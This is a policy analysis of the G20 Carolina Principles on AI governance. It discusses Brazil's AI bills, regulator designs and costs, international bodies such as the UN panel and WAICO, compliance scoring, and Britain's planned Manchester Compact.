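The power to write general rules is harder to defend. Palma, who supports the system, warned that this power was unlimited as the Senate had drafted it, because the bill does not define "general rules". The ANPD could write such detailed rules on medical AI that it left Anvisa little to decide. She proposed confining the power to four subjects:

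- cases that a law specifically assigns to the ANPD
- the exercise of the rights in the bill
- safeguards against systemic risks and emergencies
- coordination of the system

The government's companion bill, sent soon afterwards, only partly fixes the problem. It would require the ANPD's binding rules to be "necessary" for compliance with the law, and it names three subjects for them, but the word "including" leaves the list open. The ANPD would have to consult the other regulators before issuing a rule but would not have to follow their advice.

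General-purpose models raise the opposite problem, because too many bodies would have power over them. The ANPD and every sectoral regulator could designate a general-purpose model as having "material relevance". The telecoms regulator, the central bank and the ANPD could each designate the same chatbot and expect different things of its developer. Giving that power to the ANPD alone would be simpler and closer to III.2.

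| Task under the bills | Who performs it already | Would the new power stop at the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific rules for AI in medicine, telecoms and securities | Sectoral regulators | Yes, since it stays with them |
| General rules for AI in every sector | Nobody, except on personal data | No, unless Congress lists the subjects |
| Challenges to automated decisions | The ANPD, if the decision is fully automated and uses personal data | Mostly, since it extends an existing right |
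| Oversight of AI where there is no sectoral regulator | Nobody routinely | Yes, though a decree would help draw the boundary |
| Oversight of general-purpose models | Nobody, except on personal data | No, because several regulators could designate the same model |
| Coordination of regulators' work on AI | Nobody across all sectors | Mostly, though ministers on the council would gain influence over regulators |

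Brazil's bills therefore meet the test in their most important part but fail it in two places where the drafting is loose. Neither failure is a reason to abandon the bills, and Congress could correct both with a few lines.

Deputies have also been working on narrower bills. In June the Chamber's science committee approved a bill that would give consumers a right to human review of automated decisions and require audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The bill would provide the right to a human reviewer that was vetoed in 2019. In August the committee approved another bill, which would apply data protection rules to the data that AI systems use (Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial* (2026)). It is less clear what this would add, because Brazil's data protection law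 already covers personal data whatever technology processes it.

### How each side could quote the Principles

Supporters of the bills could cite clause III.1, where the G20 ministers praise "domain expertise, enforcement tools, and contextual understanding of risks". Under the bills, sectoral regulators keep all three and gain clearer powers over AI. The same clause asks governments to incorporate "lessons learned across technology applications", which requires someone to collect those lessons. In clause III.2, the ministers want new rules to "address gaps", which is a good description of a residual regulator's job. If anyone abroad objected, supporters could point to the preamble, which calls on members to "develop their own policies".

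An opponent of the bill would quote the rest of III.2, which reserves new regulation for matters that existing law "cannot adequately address". Regulators in medicine, telecoms and finance have started work on AI without the bill, so existing law seems able to address a good deal. The opponent could also cite III.3, on "relying on existing legal frameworks where possible", and III.6, on the "opportunity cost" of delay. For example, a small company that makes scheduling software for clinics might spend months finding out whether its product counts as high-risk.

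The opponent would also have a reasonable objection about expertise. In a presentation to deputies, published by the Câmara dos Deputados, a critic argued that the ANPD's expertise is in personal data, which most uses of AI do not involve. The critic wanted sectoral agencies to have final authority in their fields, and ministries to regulate the fields that have no agency. The members of this system would elect one of their own as coordinator every two years.

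Each side is right about a different part of the bills. The opponent's quotations are a strong argument against an unlimited power to write general rules, but a weak one against the residual power, because the actions of the medical council and Anatel do not help a job applicant. The critic's alternative would also need new regulators inside several ministries, which, according to the presentation itself, would first need training. This could easily create more new bodies than the government has proposed.

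### Four designs and what they cost

A government that wants to stay close to the Principles has at least four designs to choose from, and it can combine them.

**Giving new powers to an existing regulator** is the option closest to clause III.1. The government can use an organisation that already has lawyers, inspectors and an office. It would still need a new law and specialists, who become expensive if every regulator hires its own. Twelve regulators with five AI specialists each would need 60 people, while a shared team of 20 might do much of the same work. An existing regulator may also be busy. ANPD's *Nota Técnica 20* (2026) describes how the ANPD was becoming a full regulatory agency while taking on new duties to protect children and women online. The AI bill would add to these duties.

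**A coordinating body** is probably the cheapest option. It needs a small secretariat and some of the regulators' time, and it can help them reuse one another's tests. The rotating leadership proposed by the Brazilian critic would keep any one agency from dominating, though a new coordinator would have to learn the job every two years. But monthly meetings would not enable regulators to inspect hiring software if none of them already can.

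**A testing institute** costs more because it needs specialised engineers and computing power. Australia's AI plan set aside A$29.9 million for its institute. Such a body fits easily with the Principles, but it has to persuade developers to share their models. Britain has done so, but American or Chinese developers may be less willing to share models with a country that has a smaller market and no leading laboratories.

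**A narrow authority for general-purpose models** would fill the clearest gap in most countries. It could require developers to give it access and to correct dangerous faults. It would need the same scarce engineers as an institute, plus lawyers and investigators. The EU AI Office's evaluation unit has only 36 people, so even a rich bloc may staff this work thinly. The authority's leverage would also depend on the size of the market. A threat to order a model withdrawn from Brazil, with more than 200 million people, should matter to a developer. In a much smaller country, the same order might hurt local users more than the company. The authority would not cover hiring software or credit scores built on older methods.

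| Design | Main cost | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| New powers for an existing regulator | A law, and specialists in each regulator that gets them | Problems outside that regulator's field or skills |
| Coordinating body | A small secretariat and regulators' time | Anything that no member has the power to stop |
| Testing institute | Engineers and computing power | Developers that refuse access, and any response to bad results |
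| Narrow authority for general-purpose models | Engineers, lawyers and a new law | Most AI made for a single purpose, such as hiring |

For most members, the best start is probably a combination of the first two designs, with a shared technical team that any regulator can call on. It costs little, fits III.1 and would show fairly quickly which problems nobody can handle. A government could then use that evidence to justify something larger under III.2. But dangerous models may arrive before the evidence does, so a large member with influence over developers has a reason to set up the narrow authority sooner.

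### Members with few well-staffed regulators

The advice to use existing regulators assumes that a country has regulators able to take on the work. Britain and the United States have dozens, and some still struggle. The African Union, a G20 member, has 55 member states, and several still lack a working data protection authority. Clause III.1 offers little to a government in that position, since it may have no expertise or enforcement tools to build on. Such a government could cite the words "where appropriate" to argue that the advice does not suit its situation.

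The problem also exists inside large countries. Palma contrasted Anatel, which she thought fully capable of regulating AI, with regulators that are still building their skills. A speaker at a Câmara dos Deputados hearing said 42 public bodies were using 117 AI systems and only eight bodies had guidelines for them. The speaker also worried that states and municipalities have very different capacities, and suggested lighter rules for small towns.

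Weak regulators do not necessarily justify a new agency, because it would have to recruit from the same small pool of people. Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) reported that the withdrawal of the country's draft made commentators doubt the state's ability to regulate AI at all. One document is not a fair basis for judging a whole government, but a department that published invented sources without noticing would have had trouble finding qualified staff for a commission, an ethics board and a regulatory authority at once.

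Scarcity is a better argument for putting the few available specialists in one place. If a country has eight people who can test an AI system and spreads them across eight regulators, none of them has a colleague to check their work. They would be more useful as a single team inside the strongest regulator, which might be the central bank or the telecoms regulator. That regulator would lend them to the health ministry when a hospital wanted to buy the X-ray tool.

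A country can also rely on reviews done abroad. Many medicines regulators already accept some approvals from better-funded foreign regulators, and they could do the same for the X-ray tool. Testing the tool on a few hundred past scans from the country's own hospitals would then catch some of its worst failures on local patients, at a small fraction of the cost of a full review.

The Principles offer little help with any of this. In clause III.9, the ministers support "capacity building" and the sharing of good practice, but only through voluntary cooperation, with no money or deadline attached. A government with weak regulators that took III.1 seriously would have to pay for stronger ones itself.

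## Do the Principles stand in the way of international AI bodies?

The Carolina Principles neither endorse nor forbid an international body for AI. The G20 ministers came closest to the subject in the preamble, where they called on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing emerging technologies "while allowing for engagement in international discussions". They repeated the sentence word for word in the Chapel Hill statement.

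In the Principles, the G20 ministers accepted at least one kind of international body, whose work governments can use or ignore. They promote "voluntary international cooperation" in clause III.9 and support international standards from "standards development organizations" in III.4. The best known of these organizations, the International Organization for Standardization in Geneva, has its own staff, committees and votes. An opponent of international bodies could fairly argue that the ministers excluded such bodies by mentioning only discussions elsewhere, but these two clauses go further than discussions.

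The ministers' view of a body that could bind its members is less clear, because they left open what "voluntary" means. The word might describe only the decision to join, as when a country chooses to ratify a treaty and then has to obey it. It might also mean that a country must stay free to refuse each request.

### What the G20 promised in 2019 and 2023

Earlier G20 texts were more supportive of international governance. In 2019, under Japan's presidency, members adopted the G20 AI Principles, a non-binding set of values such as fairness, transparency and accountability. They took the wording from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The principles also recommend that governments cooperate on trustworthy AI. At the New Delhi summit in 2023, G20 leaders reaffirmed the principles and promised to promote "further discussions on international governance for AI".

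*The G20's quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2025) examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that every presidency had treated AI governance as a matter for cooperation, never as a race between rivals. In 2025, the South African chair of a G20 task force on AI again stressed "global AI governance" in which developing countries could take part. That was a chair's statement, so it is weaker evidence of what the other members wanted.

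In New Delhi in 2023, the G20 leaders made international governance a goal, while the ministers in Chapel Hill only allowed members to discuss it. Neither document adopted in Chapel Hill uses the phrase "international governance". The change is fairly small, because the leaders also promised only to talk, and they have not withdrawn that promise. In the Chapel Hill statement, the ministers still "acknowledge" the 2019 AI Principles, though that is a weaker word than "reaffirm". South Africa, which had pressed the subject as the previous host, was absent and could not ask for more.

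### Why US officials reject global governance

The firm objections to international bodies come from US speeches. In September 2025, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", as Axios (2025) reported. That year the United States also told the UN committee on disarmament and security that controlling AI through global bodies was "counterproductive". At the India summit in February 2026, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI".

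In the two speeches, Kratsios argued that AI governance should be local because it has to meet the needs of particular people. He said that central bureaucracies stifle innovation, and that the more control they gather, the greater the danger that someone will use AI for tyranny. In India, he added that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He complained of "a general atmosphere of fear" in international forums and named the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance as an example.

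The argument for local rules works well for the tool that reads chest X-rays, since hospitals, patients and medical law differ from country to country. It is much weaker for a model that can find unknown flaws in software, because that model is as dangerous to a hospital in Lagos as to one in Lyon. The warning about tyranny would matter if someone proposed a world regulator that could switch models off. But a national government can also centralise control, as the US Commerce Department did in June with its letter to Anthropic.

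The United States had not always taken this position. In March 2024 it led the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which all 193 member states adopted without a vote. The Stimson Center, a US think tank, noted that the US tone was different in the Security Council debate 18 months later.

US officials have been more flexible than the speeches suggest. According to Brookings, the United States signed the Delhi Declaration at the India summit along with 91 countries and international organisations, including China and the EU. It had refused to sign the statement from the Paris summit a year earlier. Signing did not commit the United States to accept any international authority over AI, and Kratsios evidently saw no contradiction.

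### What exists so far

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two mechanisms. The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year. A UN advisory board had recommended such a panel in 2024, as Common Dreams noted. UN secretary-general António Guterres announced in February 2026 that the panel had been formed, according to an AFP story in TheNigeriaLawyer. By September a UN panel had warned that AI was developing faster than scientific understanding and government policy, The Next Web reported.

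The second mechanism is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies and researchers. Delegates put their views on record at its opening session in New York in September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The General Assembly scheduled the next sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither mechanism can make rules, and neither deals with military AI.

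China has gone further and founded an organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which its government proposed in July 2025. A year later 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Russia and Indonesia were among them, and Caixin Global (2026) also lists Brazil, so with China at least four G20 members took part. WAICO is outside the UN system, though Guterres attended the ceremony. He said the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

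WAICO's powers look modest. Its main functions are to harmonise technical standards, help AI systems work together and support open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities. A council makes decisions and a secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. By November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to approve the agreement, but the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational (EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026)).

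National testing institutes have their own network, whose members include Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya. The United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The institutes compare methods and run joint tests, for example of how a model behaves in different languages. In December 2025 they replaced "safety" in the network's name with measurement and evaluation, which fits the terms the United States uses. The ministers in Chapel Hill likewise encouraged members to "advance measurement science for AI". It is harder to tell how much the network achieved in 2026. It can only do this work if its members have models to test, and the secret US review framework may restrict what developers can share abroad.

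Finally, the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up, already watches for AI dangers in one sector. Its chair told G20 finance ministers meeting in Asheville that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability, The Next Web reported. The ministers supported investment in AI but also called for responsible innovation and financial stability, according to CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* (2026). At the Chapel Hill meeting, held in the same state that week, US officials were urging another group of G20 ministers not to set up new bodies.

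| Body | Position in early December 2026 | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Formed in February 2026 | Assess the evidence and warn governments | Recommend particular laws or inspect a company |
| UN Global Dialogue | Opened in September 2025 | Bring nearly all governments together | Make binding decisions |
| WAICO | Founded in July 2026, not yet fully operational | Harmonise standards among members and help poorer ones use AI | Test American models without their developers' consent |
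| Network of testing institutes | Active since 2024, recent joint work unclear | Agree on test methods and compare results | Obtain a model that a developer or government withholds |
| Financial Stability Board | Long established | Track AI risks across finance and recommend a common response | Compel a country to act, or deal with AI outside finance |

The Financial Stability Board fits the reasoning of clause III.1 best, because it is an existing body with expertise in its field. Medicine has a similar body, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, to which the FDA belongs. In January 2025 it published ten principles for developing medical devices that use machine learning. A government that wanted common international expectations for the X-ray tool could start with the forum's principles and would not need a world AI agency. No comparable body exists for the most capable general-purpose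 models, either internationally or nationally.

### Would a common body help?

The most direct argument for an international AI body is that harm crosses borders. Suppose a developer in one country publishes a model's weights, and a criminal in a second country uses the model to attack a hospital in a third, which loses its patients' records. The hospital's government had no say in how the model was tested. It can tighten hospital security, but it cannot act against the developer without another government's help.

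Capacity also varies widely between countries. At the Security Council debate in September 2025, according to a United Nations transcript, Algeria's foreign minister said that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary regulations on information technology. He added that Africa had 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted a global framework because a few countries and companies did so much of the AI development and rule-making. A government with no one able to test a frontier model would benefit from trustworthy results from a shared laboratory.

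Some advocates want much more than shared tests. An article on the Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, argued for a treaty-based organisation, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would harmonise safety standards and monitor whether countries complied. The analogy is only partly convincing, because nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and seal it in a container, while anyone who obtains a model's weights can quickly copy them. Inspectors would have a better chance of checking the large data centres where companies train such models, because the buildings are hard to hide.

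Speed is a problem for any of these plans. The UN took well over a year after its advisory board's report to set up a working panel, and the panel can only advise. The IAEA began work in 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it. AI developers now release several generations of models in three years. The opponents' point about slowness applies more to a new treaty body than to existing ones such as the Financial Stability Board, which issued its warning without a new treaty.

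The hardest objection concerns who would control the body. Russia told the Security Council that the council was the wrong place to discuss AI, partly because of a "clear and unnatural overrepresentation of Western states". Ten months later it joined WAICO, an organisation that China had proposed and would host. Washington has the opposite worry. The international law professor Magliveras (2026) noted the suggestion that China would use WAICO to influence discussions at the UN, and thought WAICO's work could become a cornerstone of any UN legal instrument on AI.

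This makes rival groups of countries more likely than one common body. WAICO's signatories were countries of the Global South, according to CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). Without the United States, it has no power over most of the leading developers. The US-led forum that Sam Altman proposed in July would have the same problem with Chinese developers. The Next Web added that a country hosting most of the leading developers gains less from international oversight than countries hosting none, and that poorer countries would gain most from common standards but have the least power to insist on them.

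Rivals would have less to fear from a body with a narrow job. Governments could agree, for instance, to exchange reports of serious AI incidents or to use the same test for whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Each would still decide for itself what to do with the results. Such an agreement would fit easily within clause III.9 and would help the hospital's government somewhat, since it would at least learn of the danger.

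### Can a country sign the Principles and back such a body?

China has plainly not taken the Principles as a reason to stop pursuing WAICO. It signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July 2026 and agreed to the Carolina Principles on 2 September. Its legislature then ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). President Xi Jinping's contribution to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a magazine for the December summit, is titled "We need just, equitable artificial intelligence governance".

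We can infer little from China's conduct alone, because a government can ignore a non-binding text. But the text's wording gives China a good defence, whatever its reasons for signing. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Wimbledon* case in 1923 that the right to enter into international engagements is an attribute of state sovereignty. On that view, China exercised its sovereignty when it ratified the agreement. Chinese diplomats were also invoking sovereignty before Chapel Hill. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026) describes a paper that China submitted in July.

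A critic could reply that a country can use its sovereignty to give some of it away, and that the ministers asked members to *preserve* it. On that reading, WAICO would be acceptable as long as members could ignore its standards, but doubtful if its council started to bind them. Magliveras suggested that WAICO might produce legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. Even so, the objection would be strongest if the council could bind a member that had voted against a rule.

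A larger problem for the strict reading is that the European Union also agreed to the Principles. Germany, France and Italy have given the EU the power to make AI law that binds them, and a majority of member states can adopt such law even if one objects. The EU's AI Office can have a model withdrawn in all 27 countries. If pooling authority over AI were incompatible with preserving national sovereignty, those three governments would already have been in breach of the Principles when they agreed to them.

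## Can a non-binding G20 text change what governments do?

A text without legal force can still influence governments if people find it useful to quote. Officials and lobbyists can cite it at home, negotiators can build later G20 texts on it, and a powerful member can bring it up in trade talks. By early December 2026 there was very little public evidence that anyone had used the Carolina Principles in these ways. The wording is also loose enough that most members could claim to follow it without changing anything.

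### Quoting the Principles at home

Suppose a health ministry and a digital ministry disagree over a bill that would put hospital AI under a new authority. The health ministry can point out that their government agreed in Chapel Hill to apply existing sector frameworks. The digital ministry can still argue for the bill, but it now has to explain why those frameworks are not appropriate.

The Next Web made a broader version of this point on 1 September, before the ministers adopted anything. It argued that governments cite agreed G20 language when they act at home, and that this language affects what regulators "believe they have licence to do". It also expected a G20 consensus against international oversight to make European enforcement look like an outlier.

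The clearest domestic uses of the text so far have been in the United States, mostly to claim credit. Lutnick said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's 2 September press release, *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), that the ministers' statement "gives entrepreneurs the confidence to invest in their ideas". Five days later, Bolt (2026) celebrated the accord in *President Trump Just Scored a Major AI Win at the G20*, an article on the conservative site Townhall that was apparently prompted by one of Trump's social media posts.

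Outside the US government, no minister, legislator, regulator or industry group is known to have cited the Principles in a national debate since early September. Commentators in China and Taiwan wrote about them, but mainly to explain what Washington and Beijing wanted. Some citations may be in lobbying letters that reporters never see, and three months is a short time for most legislatures.

British ministers had a good opportunity to use clause III.1, though. They had to answer a parliamentary committee that wanted a single AI regulator, and the clause closely matches their own case for relying on existing ones. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported a different reason for delay on 2 December. The government wants international agreement on AI safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law, and hopes to reach that agreement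 during its G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 therefore did enter a national debate about AI law, but through an agreement that has not yet been reached.

Non-binding text is most likely to change the law when it gives lawmakers wording they need. The EU needed a definition of an AI system for its AI Act, for example, and used nearly the same words as the OECD's non-binding definition. The Principles offer no definitions or thresholds to copy. Their most usable part is clause III.2, which a parliament could turn into a rule that ministries must list the existing laws on a subject, and any gaps in them, before proposing a new law on AI.

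### Building later texts on earlier ones

Diplomats like to reuse wording that every member has accepted because they don't have to negotiate it again. G20 leaders returned to the 2019 G20 AI Principles several times. In 2020 they acknowledged a collection of national policies for putting the principles into practice, in 2021 they promised to advance the principles with small companies in mind, and in 2023 they reaffirmed them. The 2023 declaration also promised a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" to AI, so the leaders had already backed part of the American message in Chapel Hill.

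Repetition kept the 2019 principles in circulation, but it is hard to name a law that a country passed because of them. The same could happen to the Carolina Principles.

Small changes in wording may matter more than how often the text is repeated. The ministers' own summary of clause III.2, issued the day they adopted the clause, omitted the word "adequately". If a leaders' declaration also omitted "where appropriate" from III.1, opponents of AI agencies would have a much better quotation than anything in the Principles.

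### US pressure on European digital rules

The Trump administration has been using "tariffs and other measures" to press the EU to ease digital rules that the biggest American technology companies oppose, according to the Bloomberg report in The Star of 3 September. The report does not connect this pressure to the Principles, and no US official is known to have cited them in a tariff dispute since.

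The longer Chapel Hill statement is more useful to an official who wants to challenge another government's AI rules. In it, the G20 ministers affirm that technical standards and regulations should "avoid creating unnecessary obstacles to international trade". They also seek to "identify and address unnecessary market access barriers", such as needless rules that data must stay inside a country. A US negotiator could argue that the AI Act's duties on foreign developers are such an obstacle, and that the EU has agreed to avoid those.

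The EU would have good answers. It can say the obligations it imposes are necessary. The passage on market barriers is about supply chains, and the ministers qualified it with respect for "applicable legal frameworks", which include the AI Act. The phrase about obstacles to trade closely resembles one in the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers, which already binds the EU on goods. The G20 version is not limited to goods, so it might help a little in a dispute over an online chatbot, but no trade panel would enforce it.

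In August 2025, a year before the Principles, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to American companies. Such tariffs would put pressure on the EU with or without a G20 text to support them, because they would cost European exporters the same amount. But a text that the EU itself accepted might make the threat look more reasonable to other governments, or to European companies that want lighter rules.

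### A perfect score for a promise about AI

The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto checks whether members keep the promises their leaders make. Its *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) covers nine promises from September 2023 to October 2024. One was to promote international cooperation on AI and "further discussions on international governance for AI". All 20 members assessed received the top score of +1.00.

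| Score | What the member did |
|---|---|
| +1 | Promoted international cooperation on AI and also furthered discussions on governing it |
| 0 | Promoted cooperation, but did nothing for the discussions on governance |
| −1 | Did neither |

The group also converts the average to a percentage, so that −1 becomes 0 per cent, 0 becomes 50 per cent and +1 becomes 100 per cent. If ten of the 20 members had promoted cooperation but not discussions on governance, the average would have been +0.50, or 75 per cent.

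The researchers set a low bar for compliance. A "verbal reference affirmation" could count towards cooperation, so a government could earn credit by publicly supporting the idea. A government could also "promote" something by continuing an existing effort, as Raina and Batra specify that a new initiative was not necessary.

The evidence in Argentina's entry, for example, includes a regional conference, membership of a group of countries that support a voluntary code for AI developers, and a seminar on web accessibility and AI. The seminar took place ten days after the New Delhi summit ended, so Argentina had almost certainly planned it before the leaders made their promise.

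The entry also cites the UN General Assembly's March 2024 resolution on AI. The Assembly adopted it by consensus, so any G20 country could cite it as a sign of cooperation, and a measure that gives credit for joining it can hardly distinguish keen members from reluctant ones.

The researchers reasonably applied the leaders' own wording. The leaders promised to cooperate and talk, and they did, but the score does not show whether the promise caused any of it. Britain, for instance, had announced its first AI safety summit in June 2023, three months before the leaders met in New Delhi.

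The score also did not predict much. The United States received +1 for promoting talks on international governance, but less than a year after the scoring period ended, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

### What would count as breaking the Principles?

By the same method, a member could comply with clause III.1 as soon as its medicines regulator applied device law to one AI product. Most members probably did this before September. The Principles only state aims, so even an unsuccessful attempt might count. Setting up an AI agency would not in itself breach the clause, because the agency could leave the sectoral rules in place.

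Some conduct would still be hard to reconcile with the text.

| Clause | What would probably be enough to comply | What would be hard to defend |
|---|---|---|
| III.1, on sector frameworks | The medical regulator applies device law to the tool that reads chest X-rays | Taking the tool away from that regulator without checking whether its rules work |
| III.2, on gaps | A ministry lists the existing laws and aims its bill at what they miss | Making the tool's maker prove its accuracy twice, to two bodies, in the same way |
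| III.3, on clarity | A regulator publishes guidance on when a chatbot counts as a medical device | Reviewing products under rules that the government keeps secret |
| III.6, on opportunity cost | An official estimate of what patients lose while they wait for the tool | Refusing to consider that loss at all |

Secrecy is the only possible breach with a known example, since the United States was still withholding its framework for reviewing frontier models in early November. But US officials could argue that national security is one of the "unique national circumstances" that the G20 ministers allow for in the preamble. A breach would be beyond dispute only if a government more or less admitted that it had ignored its existing regulators for no reason.

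A stricter assessment would look for changes in behaviour, so a medicines regulator doing its usual work would not be good evidence of influence. It could examine whether a government published a check for gaps before it proposed a new AI rule, and whether it then altered the proposal. If Brazil's deputies limited the data protection agency's power to write general rules and cited clause III.2, that would be good evidence.

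### The draft declaration for Miami

G20 leaders will meet on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf club in Doral, near Miami. Bloomberg reported in The Star on 3 September that the Principles would go to them for formal adoption. The subject fits the summit's themes, which include "smart regulation" and support for "super intelligence", according to the pre-summit book from Global Governance Media.

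Most of the public statements about the draft declaration come from Russian officials:

- **3 October:** Russia's sherpa, Denis Agafonov, told reporters that the sherpas had discussed the draft at their third meeting, in Washington, according to Коммерсантъ's *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* (2026).
- **7 November:** Alexander Pankin, a deputy foreign minister, said that negotiations were in full swing and that the text was built around key economic problems, as reported by Карпенко (2026), in *МИД России сообщил о подготовке итогового документа саммита G20 в США*.
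- **4 December:** Marat Berdyev, Russia's ambassador for G20 affairs, called the draft advanced but said members still disagreed on some sections, trade in particular, according to РИА Новости's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026).

Berdyev was speaking to the newspaper Izvestia, which reported that the United States wanted the declaration to legitimise its tariffs and that other members objected. None of these reports mentions AI, so ten days before the summit the public did not know whether or how the draft addressed the Principles.

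The leaders seem likely to adopt the Principles, because the ministers have already agreed to them and no member has publicly objected since. Endorsing the Principles would make them the leaders' own position, while "taking note" of them would commit the leaders to very little. The dispute over tariffs could also prevent a joint declaration, in which case the Principles might keep only the ministers' backing.

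### Britain's plans for 2027

Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit, and its plans have changed a good deal in a year. The UK government's November 2025 announcement, *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20*, emphasised growth, fair trade and investment. By September 2026, Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and AI had become central to its G20 plans.

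Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported on 22 September that Burnham wanted Britain to act as an "honest broker" for a global agreement. B.T. reported the next day, in *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026), that he had told the UN General Assembly that Britain would work towards common global principles and standards that provide transparency and access. Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, reported the same day that Burnham also wanted governments, not technology companies, to take the biggest decisions about AI.

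On 30 November the plan was named the Manchester Compact. It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Burnham said people must remain able to direct advanced AI.

Britain could pursue all of this and still say it was following the Carolina Principles. The break-in at Hugging Face showed how unclear the duty to report an AI incident can be, which is the kind of gap clause III.2 describes. Britain's existing AI Security Institute could carry out safety checks, but it depends on developers' cooperation, so compulsory checks would need a new law. Britain is putting the international agreement, the Compact, before its own AI law, so a delay to the Compact may delay the law too.

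The Compact also faces American reservations, China's own ambitions, pressure from large technology companies and a tight timetable, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report from 4 December. The headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing", which suggests that Britain might go ahead with only some of the members. That would avoid the G20's need for consensus, but if the United States and China stayed out, the Compact would lack the two governments with the most influence over the leading developers.
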